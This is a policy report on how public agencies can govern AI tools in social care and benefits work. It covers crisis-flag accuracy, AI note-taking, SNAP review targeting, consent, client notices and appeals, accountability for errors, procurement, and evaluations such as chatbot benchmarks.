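The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare urgent cases are. In a supplier's test set where half the messages were urgent, about 95 per cent of the same tool's flags would be correct. If only 20 of the agency's 10,000 contacts were urgent, fewer than 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. At the DWP's volume, a tool that flagged 5 per cent of non-urgent messages would produce nearly 100,000 false flags a month. A buyer should therefore ask for a test on its own contacts.

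Workers who see mostly false flags may begin to dismiss them all. In hospitals, where monitors sound constantly, this is called alarm fatigue. An agency can reduce it by combining repeated flags about the same event and by keeping routine problems, such as a missing form, out of the channel it uses for warnings of danger. It should also record how long each flag waits and what the worker does about it. If one trigger almost never leads to action, managers should first check whether the flags were wrong or staff had stopped reading them.

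Missed cases are harder to count. At the middle setting, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged contacts are urgent, and a random sample of 200 would include none of them about four times in five. The agency therefore also has to review later emergencies and complaints to check whether an earlier contact should have been flagged.

### Can a chatbot recognise a crisis and act on it?

Recent tests suggest that chatbots are better at recognising a crisis than at directing the person to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and the criteria for a good reply to each conversation. The median model met 82.5 per cent of the criteria for recognising distress but 70.3 per cent of those for directing the person to practical help.

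Models missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3 per cent of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In most of the conversations with a missed step, the model still pointed to some human help, but 18 per cent of them ended with a reply that offered none. The best model overall missed a step in 15.9 per cent of the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis.

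The conversations were in English and the users were fictional. Three AI models judged the replies, although on a sample they agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The study tested general chatbots rather than a social services tool connected to a duty team. Still, it gives an agency a good reason to separate detection from response. The model can flag a concern, but ordinary software with fixed instructions should then alert the duty worker. If the client is using a chatbot, the software should show a clinician-approved message with an emergency number until a person joins.

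An agency should also be wary of supplier tests that check only whether a reply was kind or contained a helpline number. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated a suicidal teenage girl talking to several chatbots. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which used a test set of 2,046 examples, likewise found that some replies were inappropriate or harmful, especially on self-harm and suicide.

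### A disclosure that never reaches the trigger

An escalation trigger that relies on an AI summary will miss anything the summary leaves out. Before the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for doctors, evaluators had them write up recordings of two simulated consultations. Seventeen of the 20 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation, and six did so in both, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Doctors pushed back on the audit, JMIR reports, and the tools may have improved since the tests.

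Escalation triggers should be based on the full transcript rather than the summary. Even the full transcript will not capture a bruise, a frightened look or a sentence the microphone failed to pick up, so the absence of an alert should never count as evidence that a home is safe. Before a worker closes a visit, the system should prompt her to say whether she saw or heard anything that suggests danger. She should also be able to raise a flag herself without waiting for the draft.

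### Using AI to direct SNAP reviews

States with high SNAP error rates want to check cases before they pay, but cannot check them all. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises them to review a smaller, targeted group and then assess whether the reviews found enough errors to justify the staff time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used a simulation to compare ways of choosing which cases to review.

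He used federal records in which state auditors had established the correct benefit for a random sample of households. The simulation covered 48 states and the District of Columbia. One method used a statistical model, trained on cases from 2022 and 2023, to rank the 2024 cases by risk of error. For another, he assumed that a language model would read each case file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage on a payslip that a caseworker had entered wrongly. A third combined the two, so that reviewers checked the language model's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched cases without flags.

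In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above the 6 per cent error rate that triggers cost sharing. The combined method brought 26 of them below that rate, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. In the 25 jurisdictions that both the combined method and risk scores alone brought below 6 per cent, risk scores alone typically required about seven times as much review time as the combined method.

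Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI's flags instead of running a language model on case files. He took the errors in the federal records, left some out at random and added false ones. He assumed that the AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. A reviewer was assumed to need 5 minutes to check a flag and to correct 80 per cent of the real errors. He also assumed that an ordinary search of one part of a case would take 10 minutes and succeed half the time. The sevenfold saving depends heavily on these numbers. When he raised the success rate of ordinary searches to 80 per cent, risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method.

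The study did not separately vary the share of flags that are correct, although that share may matter most. If 80 per cent are correct, a reviewer spends about 6 minutes checking flags for each real error, compared with 25 minutes if 20 per cent are correct. The costs also exclude building the software and correcting the errors. The study gives good reason to run a pilot on real case files, but it doesn't show how much a state would save.

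### Who waits, and who comes under suspicion?

As Chohlas-Wood acknowledges, the simulation did not measure delays, extra demands for documents or wrongful refusals. The study also does not report which groups would be reviewed most. The risk model uses household size, income, rent and other expenses, so it could well select large families and people with changing wages more often than pensioners on fixed incomes. If the state reviewed 30 per cent of working families and 5 per cent of pensioners, and each review added five days, working families would be six times as likely to face that delay, even if every payment were eventually correct.

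Arizona shows why a state has to measure access as well as accuracy. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* praises the state for using data to find high-risk cases for an expert team to review. Yet Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) report in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that the number of Arizonans receiving SNAP fell by more than half in the ten months after the 2025 law passed. They blame heavy document requirements and a lack of staff, not the targeted reviews. But a state that watched only its payment error rate could miss a similar drop, because that rate leaves out delays and wrongful refusals.

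According to Computer Weekly, the British campaign group Big Brother Watch says the DWP's own assessments found its tools "riddled with bias". The group complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the department considers the scale of that bias too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot properly check the claim.

An agency can look for the problem by comparing how often it reviews each group, how often those reviews find an error, and how long each group waits. If reviews of disabled clients find errors half as often as other reviews do, the tool is probably sending too many disabled clients for review. The agency should also review some cases at random, or the next model will be trained mainly on people the last one flagged. If a caseworker has already found a client eligible but a reviewer hasn't reached the case by the legal deadline, the agency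 should send the payment.

Content triggers can put families under suspicion too. If a tool listens to every benefits call for signs of neglect, parents who ask for help with food are also screened for how they treat their children. In the United States, the law requires many caseworkers to report suspected child abuse, so a worker may be afraid to dismiss a flag. If workers passed on one in ten of the 495 false flags in the earlier example, about 50 families could face child protection inquiries without good reason. Some parents would avoid asking for help because of this risk.

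The DWP says its letter scanner helps it find vulnerable people quickly, but an internal assessment stated that those whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative", The Independent reports. An agency that scans messages for danger should tell people that it does. It should scan only for serious threats to someone's safety, because scanning for signs of poverty, such as an empty fridge, would flag a large share of the people who need benefits. The flag should go to a safeguarding worker and never to a fraud team. If the worker finds no danger, the agency should delete the flag from working systems so that people don't build up a history of false alarms. As with other risk entries, only a person should add a warning to the case record.

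### When should the whole system stop?

Nobody used the power to stop Robodebt. An agency is more likely to use such a power if it has agreed in advance what would make it stop a system. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which the government merged into its Government Digital Service in 2025, sets limits in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for the UK public sector. A high-risk service, such as one that prioritises benefit cases, must pause if its accuracy falls below 92 per cent. Unsupported claims should make up no more than 2 per cent of its output in tests. For the most critical services, the limits are 95 per cent for accuracy and 1 per cent for unsupported claims.

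Overall accuracy is a poor test for a crisis trigger. In the example with 100 urgent cases among 10,000, the tool at the middle setting classifies about 95 per cent of contacts correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate and miss every urgent case. The agency instead needs a minimum detection rate and a limit on how long flags may wait.

When a supplier changes the underlying AI model, the CDDO reference model also sensibly applies a "presumption to pause" until the agency has tested the new version. The pause is mandatory in the most critical services. This protects the agency from changes it did not choose or notice, provided the contract requires the supplier to announce them. Officials must report the most serious incidents to senior staff within 24 hours. A tool that is putting false statements into case records needs the one-hour response in the table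 of triggers.

Agencies also need to define what counts as a run of errors. Suppose an agency checks 100 random outputs a week and normally finds serious errors in 2 per cent of them. If it pauses the tool whenever it finds six or more in a week, it will pause needlessly about once every 65 weeks. If the true error rate jumps to 8 per cent, it has about an 82 per cent chance of catching the change in the first week. Some errors should stop a function after a single case, such as a disclosure of abuse that the system detected but sent to nobody.

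Switching off a crisis trigger can leave people at risk, so the agency needs a fallback, such as a tested earlier version or enough staff to read the messages. It should practise the changeover, because an agency that has cut those staff may find that it cannot safely turn the software off. Before restarting the trigger, the named owner should test the repaired version on the cases that went wrong, and workers should recheck the contacts the faulty version handled, starting with those it did not flag.

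## How can clients learn of AI use, correct the record and appeal?

Clients can catch errors that a caseworker misses, because they know what they earn and what they said. To do this, they have to know that the agency used AI and see what the AI wrote. They also need a way to correct the record and challenge any decision based on it. They should first have a say in whether the agency records them.

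### Being told

An agency should tell clients about AI while they can still act on the information. If it uses an AI transcription tool, it should tell them in the appointment letter and again before the recording starts. If it uses software to check benefit claims, it should tell them on the application form and again in any decision the software influenced. Dumfries and Galloway has leaflets for children and families, according to CELCIS. The worker should also explain the tool aloud, because some clients can't or won't read a leaflet.

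Notices often fail because they are too general, as with Michigan's reference to "data matching and review processes". Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator considers general information, or a link to another company's privacy policy, unlikely to be enough to tell job applicants about automated decisions. That view concerns recruitment, but benefits claimants have at least as much at stake as job applicants.

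Agencies have a better reason to be vague about fraud checks. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the DWP is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. The department says some of the criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. If claimants knew exactly what triggered a review, dishonest ones could avoid it. But most people under review have done nothing wrong, since only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group. The department could keep its exact criteria secret and still tell a claimant that software selected her claim, that this is not an accusation, and which facts she needs to prove. If the review leads to a cut in her benefit, the department should tell her the facts it relied on.

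### What a public register reveals

Since February 2024, UK government departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools, a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, published such a record in October 2026. When an employer believes a care worker has harmed someone, for example, it sends the DBS a referral, and a caseworker decides what to do with it.

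Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the record at length. The tool writes a summary, with citations, of the evidence in each referral from the online portal, and the caseworker sees it on first opening the case. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, and they still review the evidence and make every decision. The record names the three AI models and lists the risks, including that staff may rely too much on the summaries. It also describes the tests, which used invented data, then 15 redacted training cases, then about 140 real cases.

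The DBS has not published how accurate the summaries were in those tests. Even if it found no serious omission in any of the 140 real cases, the true rate of such omissions could plausibly be as high as 2 per cent, or about 25 referrals a month. The automated checks compare the summary only with the passages the software retrieved, so they would not detect the omission of a page it never retrieved. Illingworth worries most that a dangerous person could be missed this way. Such an omission could also hurt an innocent care worker if the missing page were a witness statement in her favour.

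She also cannot learn from the register what the tool wrote about her. Before barring someone at its own discretion, the DBS sends a letter with the information it relies on and allows eight weeks for a reply. Two Upper Tribunal rulings show why this step matters, although neither ruling's official summary mentions AI. In *OJO v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2026), the judge found that the DBS had broken the law by barring a woman who had no chance to make her case. In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), the barring decision rested on mistakes of fact, and the DBS had to decide again. The DBS should send the AI summary too, so that the person can compare it with the evidence, but it may see no need to if it treats the summary as a reading aid rather than as evidence.

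Councils do not have to publish these records, though the Ada Lovelace Institute's Oliver Bruff recommends that they register their AI transcription tools. The DWP told the ICO that a record is mandatory for a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* suggests that software for reading handwriting could qualify if an agency used it on application forms, because misreadings might affect whose application succeeds. A tool that drafts care assessments belongs on the register for the same reason, although a council might argue that a note-taking tool meets neither condition.

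### Agreeing or declining

The best evidence on what people think of AI note-taking in social care comes from an experiment with carers in England, reported in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,127 carers through an online survey panel and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, who has trouble moving around and becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what help Alex needs.

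The researchers randomly assigned each carer one of three versions. In the first, the social worker typed notes. In the second, AI software recorded and summarised the conversation, and the social worker checked and corrected the summary. The third was the same as the second, except that nobody checked the summary. The carers rated the fairness of the process on nine measures. The table gives the average scores out of five for some of these measures.

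| The process... | Worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |

The checked summary did about as well as the worker's own notes on six of the nine measures. It did worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person, and on collecting no more information than necessary. The unchecked summary scored lowest of the three on every measure except the amount of information collected. Control was the lowest-scoring measure for all three versions, including the worker's own notes, so the carers saw a problem that councils had before they bought any AI.

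The experiment measured how people respond to a description of a check. Carers might have been less reassured if they had known that some social workers spend two minutes on theirs. The story also did not say whether Alex had agreed to the recording or would see the summary, and many carers raised both points in their comments. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that most of those who commented accepted the tools in principle but wanted assurances, such as a human check and a clear chance to consent. A smaller group, which included more of the older carers, did not want AI in social care.

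Half of the sample cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, and a tenth had been through one themselves. Meers and colleagues do not claim that the sample is representative. It also provides little evidence about parents under investigation, who have more to fear from a recording than Alex did.

For those parents, consent may not be freely given. A social worker who asks to record a mother may also recommend that a court remove her children, so even without a threat, the mother may worry that refusing will look like hiding something. Someone who needs food assistance this week may agree to anything that might speed up the claim. For this reason, data protection law in the UK and EU discourages public authorities from relying on consent. Agencies usually need another legal basis for using the data, but they should still ask before they record.

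A client who refuses should get the same appointment with the same worker, who takes notes by hand or on a laptop. Refusing must not delay or reduce the client's help, and the worker should not record it as a failure to cooperate. The client should also be able to change her mind halfway through, and the worker should then stop the recording and delete it. Managers have to allow time for writing notes without the tool. If the tool saves half an hour per note and two of a worker's 20 clients refuse each week, the worker needs an extra hour that week, or she has a reason to press clients to agree.

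A worker could ask like this:

> I'd like to record our conversation so that a computer program can draft my notes. I'll check them, and you'll get a copy. You can say no, and I'll write the notes myself. Saying no won't affect the help you get or what I think of you.

Social workers should discuss recording with children separately. Social workers told Bruff that some children were uncomfortable with a recording device because of bad experiences in police interviews, and that the device could worsen the atmosphere. A parent's agreement is not enough if the child stops talking. If several people are in the room, the worker should record only if they all agree. If she suspects that one adult controls another, she should ask each adult privately.

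An agency should ask for consent only where it will accept a refusal. If it runs a fraud check on every claim, it should say so plainly. Asking a client to sign a consent form for that check would wrongly suggest that she can refuse it.

### Seeing the record

Before the visit ends, while both still remember the conversation, the worker can read back the most important facts for the client to check: who lives in the home, what money comes in, and what the worker and client have each agreed to do. This takes a few minutes and could catch a wrong wage before it reaches the file.

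The agency should then send the approved note within a few days, without waiting for a request. One carer in the survey asked whether the person assessed would get a copy and be able to correct it, and thought this should happen automatically. In the UK and EU, people can already ask for their personal data and should normally receive it free within a month. A month is too long for a mother with a court hearing next week, and she may not know that she can ask.

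Agencies have to withhold some parts of a record, such as the name of a neighbour who reported a family to child protection. The agency should tell the client when it has left something out, so that she doesn't assume the copy is complete, unless telling her would put someone at risk. It should also agree with her on a safe way to send the record, because a letter about domestic violence could put her in danger if her partner opens it.

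Adults who grew up in care sometimes ask for their files decades later. Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway believes notes made with AI will give them a fuller account of their early years. They may also find it harder to spot anything the AI made up. Someone who was five at the time cannot check from memory whether she told a social worker that she hated her brother. She has to rely on the provenance label and on whatever her family and the agency checked when the note was new.

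### Correcting it

Suppose a disabled man tells a social worker that he used to cook for himself, but the approved note reads "he cooks for himself". He could lose several hours of help a week because of the mistake. He should be able to report it by phone, in writing or by telling any worker, and get a reply from a named person within two working days. That person should compare the note with the recording and give him a decision within ten days, or sooner if the council is about to decide on his care. Until then, the sentence should be marked "disputed", and nobody should use it as the main reason to cut his help.

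Opinions need different treatment from facts. If a note describes a client as evasive, he cannot disprove that the way he can disprove a statement about cooking. The worker should add what she saw or heard that led her to that view, and the client should be able to put his own account next to the passage, because later readers may never reach a letter at the back of the file.

Corrections commonly fail when the worker who approved the disputed sentence alone decides whether to change it. She may sincerely remember the conversation as the draft describes it, especially if she has reread the draft since. If she refuses the change, a colleague uninvolved in the case should review the evidence.

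When a client disputes a statement that AI drafted, the agency should have to show why it believes the statement. The recording may already be gone, and it would be unfair to make the client prove that he never said something. The worker's own clear memory can count as evidence, because a violent parent might dispute a true account of what he said. But if the worker cannot remember and no source survives, the agency should stop relying on the statement. When the agency corrects a record, the correction also has to reach other organisations that hold copies.

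### Challenging a decision

A client who cannot get a record corrected may still be able to appeal the decision that followed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) examined what people in North Carolina could do about the state's own use of AI. The study drew on 49 policy documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, and interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. AI models helped sort the text, but people judged the legal force of each rule.

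The researchers found no AI-specific right in force as of 8 September 2026 that would let someone challenge a state decision or have it corrected. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that direction states that it creates no enforceable right, so a client who gets no notice cannot use it to demand one. The council's July 2026 plan recommends telling people by March 2027 about AI in decisions on benefits eligibility, but this recommendation is only advisory.

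North Carolinians can still use the ordinary appeal process for public assistance, which goes from a county hearing to a state hearing and then to court. They can also see their case file. Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge these protections but point out that someone who does not know AI was involved has little reason to raise the issue.

Suppose software attributes a bakery worker's wages to a client with the same name and date of birth. The agency writes to the client that her income is too high. She brings accurate payslips from her only job to the hearing, but the official sees a second employer on the screen and suspects that she is hiding it. If the letter had explained how the software made the match, she would have known to say that the bakery employs someone else.

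She might have won with the bakery's name alone. Clients often need the underlying facts more than they need to know that a computer found them. But knowing about the software lets her lawyer ask how it matches names and whether it has mixed up other people, which could expose a fault that affects many cases.

The study may have missed rights set out in laws outside the documents the researchers collected, and they did not interview any residents. Still, rules that a government can withdraw are weak protection. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to give notice of AI use and a chance to opt out, but its replacement dropped both requirements in 2025. A new law in Colorado will give consumers notice, correction and human review. The state's attorney general will enforce it, and individuals will not be able to sue under it.

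The strongest protection for many American benefit claimants long predates these rules. New York City used to let welfare recipients object in writing before it ended their payments, but it gave them a full hearing only after the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments. An eligible person who loses her only income may be unable to eat or pay rent while she waits for a hearing, let alone fight the agency.

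The court required timely notice with detailed reasons. The recipient must be able to speak at the hearing, present evidence, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. Nobody can question a computer program as a witness, so the agency should produce the records the program used and someone who can explain what the program did with them. Claimants in MiDAS cases had nobody who could explain this.

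The ruling does not cover every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's need, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the government's interests. In England, adult social care clients cannot appeal to a tribunal. Someone who loses hours of home care has to complain to the council and then to an ombudsman, or ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful.

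### What should a notice say?

A useful notice gives the facts the agency relied on, their sources, what AI did and how the client can dispute those facts. This invented example concerns the woman whom the software confused with a bakery worker and follows the usual SNAP rules.

> 10 November 2026
>
> We plan to cut your SNAP benefit from $240 to $150 a month from 1 December because we believe you earn $375 a month from a second job at Lakeside Bakery. After the 20 per cent deduction for earnings, we count $300 of this, and your benefit falls by 30 per cent of that amount, which is $90. Your other deductions stay the same. The bakery sent a wage report for September, and an AI program matched it to you by name and date of birth. It did not compare Social Security numbers. Before making this decision, Dana Ellis, an eligibility worker, phoned the bakery, which confirmed that someone with your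 name works there. If this is not your job, you can call her at the number above, and you do not have to explain how the mistake happened. You can see the wage report and your file for free. If you want to appeal, you must ask for a hearing by 8 February 2027, by phone, by post or in person. If you ask by 30 November, you will keep getting $240 a month until the hearing decision, unless your approval period ends first. If you lose, you may have to repay the difference. You can call the same number for an interpreter or a list of free legal services.

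Writing the letter also helps the agency, because it shows how weak the evidence is. A supervisor who read the letter would ask why nobody had compared the Social Security numbers, and should stop the cut before the letter goes out. If the letter had read only "Our records show a change in your income," neither the supervisor nor the client would have seen the problem.

The warning about repayment is necessary but may frighten people out of keeping their benefit during an appeal. Where the law allows, an agency could reduce that fear by not seeking repayment from clients who appealed in good faith.

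### Asking a chatbot about the letter

Some clients will ask a chatbot to explain the letter or help them appeal. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten SNAP applicants who had each been rejected at least once. The applicants said vague rejection letters left them to reapply without knowing what had gone wrong. They also struggled to check how officials had calculated their benefits. In the interviews, they read a mock rejection letter and questioned a chatbot that the researchers had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a state policy manual.

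Many participants liked the chatbot. One preferred it to an hour on hold and found its explanation far more thorough than the letter's. But some were unsure of its answers and wanted to check them. Even the participant who praised the explanation would look for the official website and then phone the SNAP office to make sure, and so would still face the phone queue the chatbot was supposed to replace. That participant would also have called to ask whether it was safe to give the chatbot a case number, despite already sending such details to caseworkers by less secure means such as email.

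Five of the ten accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them. They avoided extra work but risked acting on a mistake, much as the Los Angeles caseworkers did. Participants also disagreed about whether AI would treat them fairly. One expected it to be neutral, after a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars. Another feared it would be quicker to refuse people.

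Jo and colleagues recruited their participants on a Reddit forum about food stamps. Nine had degrees, and most were comfortable with technology, so the study may understate the difficulties other applicants face. It shows that a client may have to do new work to use a tool meant to save her time, though it cannot show how common each reaction is.

An agency that offers such a chatbot can take on some of that work. The answers should quote the rule and link to it, and the chatbot should have the client's notice so that it can work out her deadline from it. Clients should also be able to save the conversation. If a client misses the deadline because the chatbot gave her the wrong date, the agency should still accept her appeal.

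## How can an agency tell whether the framework serves caseworkers and clients?

An agency could run its write gates, reviews and escalation triggers exactly as planned without saving caseworkers time or improving service for clients. It therefore has to measure how well the system meets both groups' needs and compare the results with what would have happened without the software.

### What caseworkers need

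Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education and practice* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025). Rothera and Macdonald surveyed 203 people in March 2025, about three-quarters of them practising social workers, and held interviews and focus groups. Participants volunteered, so the survey percentages may not describe the whole profession.

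In the survey, 83 per cent agreed that AI could reduce social workers' administrative burden, but only 62 per cent agreed that it could reduce their workload. Quicker paperwork may not reduce workload, because an employer can respond by assigning more cases, as some of the social workers who used AI feared. A caseworker benefits only if she still saves time after checking the draft, and if her employer lets her spend that time with clients or go home on time. One NHS social worker reported writing notes in 30 to 50 per cent less time and seeing clients more. Rothera and Macdonald could not establish how large the net saving usually was or how the time was used.

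Caseworkers also need training. Of 155 social workers who answered the question, 24 per cent had used generative AI without direction from their employer, and the true share may be higher because some are reluctant to admit it. Some had pasted case records into free public chatbots and thought this ethical because they had changed names and dates of birth. Among those who used AI, 37 per cent had received no training on it from their employer, and only 11 per cent reported training that encouraged them to question its output. Sixty-eight per cent of social workers felt confident they could judge the quality of AI output, but the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. An agency should therefore test this skill rather than ask caseworkers whether they have it.

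*Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025), a study with 51 practitioners from two agencies in a Southeast Asian country, shows why staff need room for their own judgement. In November 2023, 27 of the practitioners helped design a tool that turns rough notes into formal reports, assessments and plans. In May 2024, the other 24 tried it on anonymised files from their own recent cases.

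Staff liked the tool for reformatting reports, and newer staff liked having a sample plan to start from. But it recommended a family therapy workshop for a client who was reluctant to accept outside help, and cognitive behavioural therapy for a client who, in the worker's judgement, lacked the intellectual capacity for it. In a case of family conflict, the worker noticed that the tool had left out the risk of violence, which the agency puts first in every assessment.

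That worker knew the case well enough to notice. A less experienced worker said the tool could help them move a case forward "without having to consult with their supervisor", but an agency should not want staff to skip that consultation when someone may be in danger. Supervisors had a better use for the tool, as a source of questions to ask junior staff. The sessions lasted an hour at most and both agencies were already interested in adopting AI, so the study provides little evidence about how staff would use the tool after a year.

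Agencies can protect social workers' judgement with simple design choices. One English employer told Rothera and Macdonald that its home visit template has a section for the social worker's analysis, which the AI tool always leaves blank.

Caseworkers need protection from blame for faults they could not have found. Participants in the English study generally accepted that social workers should answer for the accuracy of their own records. But one systems developer worried that, in a dispute, people might trust an inaccurate transcript over the worker's memory. The worker could then face criticism for approving a wrong note and not be believed when she tried to correct it.

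### Who is responsible for an error?

Social Work England expects social workers to keep accurate records, explain how they reach decisions, and establish who is accountable for work they delegate. Its professional standards do not cover how this applies to software. Rothera and Macdonald suggest thinking of AI as an employee, since it does work for the organisation. This helps in thinking about supervision, but software, unlike an employee, cannot explain a mistake or learn from a reprimand, and its supplier can change it overnight.

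It would be fairer to hold each person or organisation responsible for the faults they could have prevented or found.

| Who | Responsible for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Errors she had the time, evidence and training to catch | She approves a weekly wage recorded as a monthly one, with the payslip open beside it |
| Manager | The team's workload and instructions | He gives each worker 30 drafts a day when tests show that 12 is the most anyone can check carefully |
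| Agency | The choice of tool, its permissions, testing and staffing | It never tests the tool on conversations with an interpreter |
| Supplier | Defects, unannounced changes and false claims about the product | Its update starts to drop the word "not", and it tells nobody |

Suppose a faulty software update turns "he does not have contact with the children" into "he does have contact with the children", and a worker with 30 drafts to check approves the note. Her manager could check the software's logs to see whether she played the recording and how long she spent on the draft. The agency could also put the same mistake in test drafts and give them to 20 of her colleagues. If 14 miss it, disciplining her would be unfair and wouldn't fix the underlying problem. If 19 catch it and the logs show that she approved the note in ten seconds, her manager should find out why. Knowingly saving a false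 statement is a different matter, because professional standards forbid falsifying records.

None of this should delay help for the client. The agency should take full responsibility to her for the error, repair the harm, and then recover what it can from the supplier. She should not have to find out whether a person or a program caused the error.

The standards also expect social workers to challenge systems that prevent good practice. Social workers are more likely to do so if they can report errors they missed without being punished. An agency that disciplines people for honest reports will soon receive fewer of them, and its error figures will fall even if the actual number of errors does not.

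### What should the contract secure?

Some employers in the English study had bought AI under their ordinary procurement rules, and Rothera and Macdonald found no clear guidelines specifically for buying AI. Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, has said it will look at whether decisions are good for children but will not evaluate the AI models, so a council cannot expect inspectors to test the product for it.

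The contract should begin with a trial on the agency's own cases and let the agency cancel afterward. It should define a serious error and set a maximum rate for such errors, because a supplier's accuracy figure may cover only the transcript. The agency should be free to publish the results, including bad ones, so that other buyers can learn from them.

The supplier should notify the agency before changing the model and keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one. It should also provide the logs and source material the agency needs to investigate a complaint or defend a decision at a hearing. The same terms should bind every subcontractor that handles the data. Neither the supplier nor its subcontractors should train a model on clients' information without the agency's explicit agreement, which the agency should refuse for case records. If the agency changes supplier,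 it must be able to take its records and their provenance labels with it in a format another system can read.

The contract should have a separate clause requiring the supplier to pay for the staff time needed to recheck records if its product caused the fault. If a faulty update affects 2,000 notes and each takes ten minutes to recheck, the work will take about 333 hours. An agency should refuse any clause that makes the worker who approves a draft liable for everything in it, because the supplier would then have little financial reason to reduce errors.

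A small agency may have to buy jointly with other agencies to get all of this. Rothera and Macdonald also recommend getting advice from experts who are independent of anyone selling the tools.

### What evaluations have measured so far

Researchers have tested AI for benefits work on simulated clients, on old claims and in live use. Their published findings do not show whether clients received the right help sooner.

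Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compiled 459 scenarios about SNAP for its *Public Benefits Bench* and uses 230 of them for its published scores. Policy experts approved the criteria for a good answer, six or seven per scenario on average. In the fullest version of the test, a model can search the web and question a client played by another AI model. On 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 77 per cent of the criteria, up from 68 per cent for the best model in the original study, published in June.

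A score of 77 per cent measures how often a model meets the marking criteria, not the share of clients who would get good advice. If a model had an independent 77 per cent chance of meeting each of seven criteria, it would meet all seven only about 16 per cent of the time. The true share should be higher than that, because a model that understands one part of a question probably understands the rest. A missed criterion could be a minor detail or the deadline for an appeal. The marking is also imperfect, because another AI model grades the answers, and it agreed with the experts on 80.6 per cent of a sample of 124 criteria. When they disagreed, the AI grader was usually stricter.

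In the benchmark, models met 28 per cent of the criteria on average when they had to answer at once. A web search alone raised this to 33 per cent, while being able to question the client raised it to 53 per cent. An agency that tests a chatbot should therefore check whether it asks about missing facts. The simulated client kept almost perfectly to the facts she was given, but a real client might forget a second job or misunderstand the question. The benchmark covers general-purpose models, not tools that an agency has connected to its own manuals, and it does not measure whether anyone's claim succeeded.

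In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) used real claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado. Their Stanford project was a collaboration with the US Department of Labor and the state agency that pays the benefit. Adjudicators, the staff who decide claims, send follow-up questions when, for example, a claimant says she quit because her workplace was unsafe and her employer disagrees. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions for the adjudicator to edit.

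Eight adjudicators worked through a set of 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The researchers chose at random which came first for each person. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts, and senior and quality assurance staff compared pairs of them without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet it cut the average drafting time by only four seconds, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.8). On complex claims, the time saved on writing was spent on editing. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool. Drafts written with it averaged 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, so claimants and employers would have to answer about 500 more questions for every 1,000 drafts.

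An agency without a comparison group might have bought this tool, because the reviewers preferred its unedited questions in 54 per cent of cases and the questions staff had originally sent in 31 per cent. But the reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without AI to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching. An agency that runs a pilot and compares this year's volunteers with last year's records can mistake such effects for a benefit of the software.

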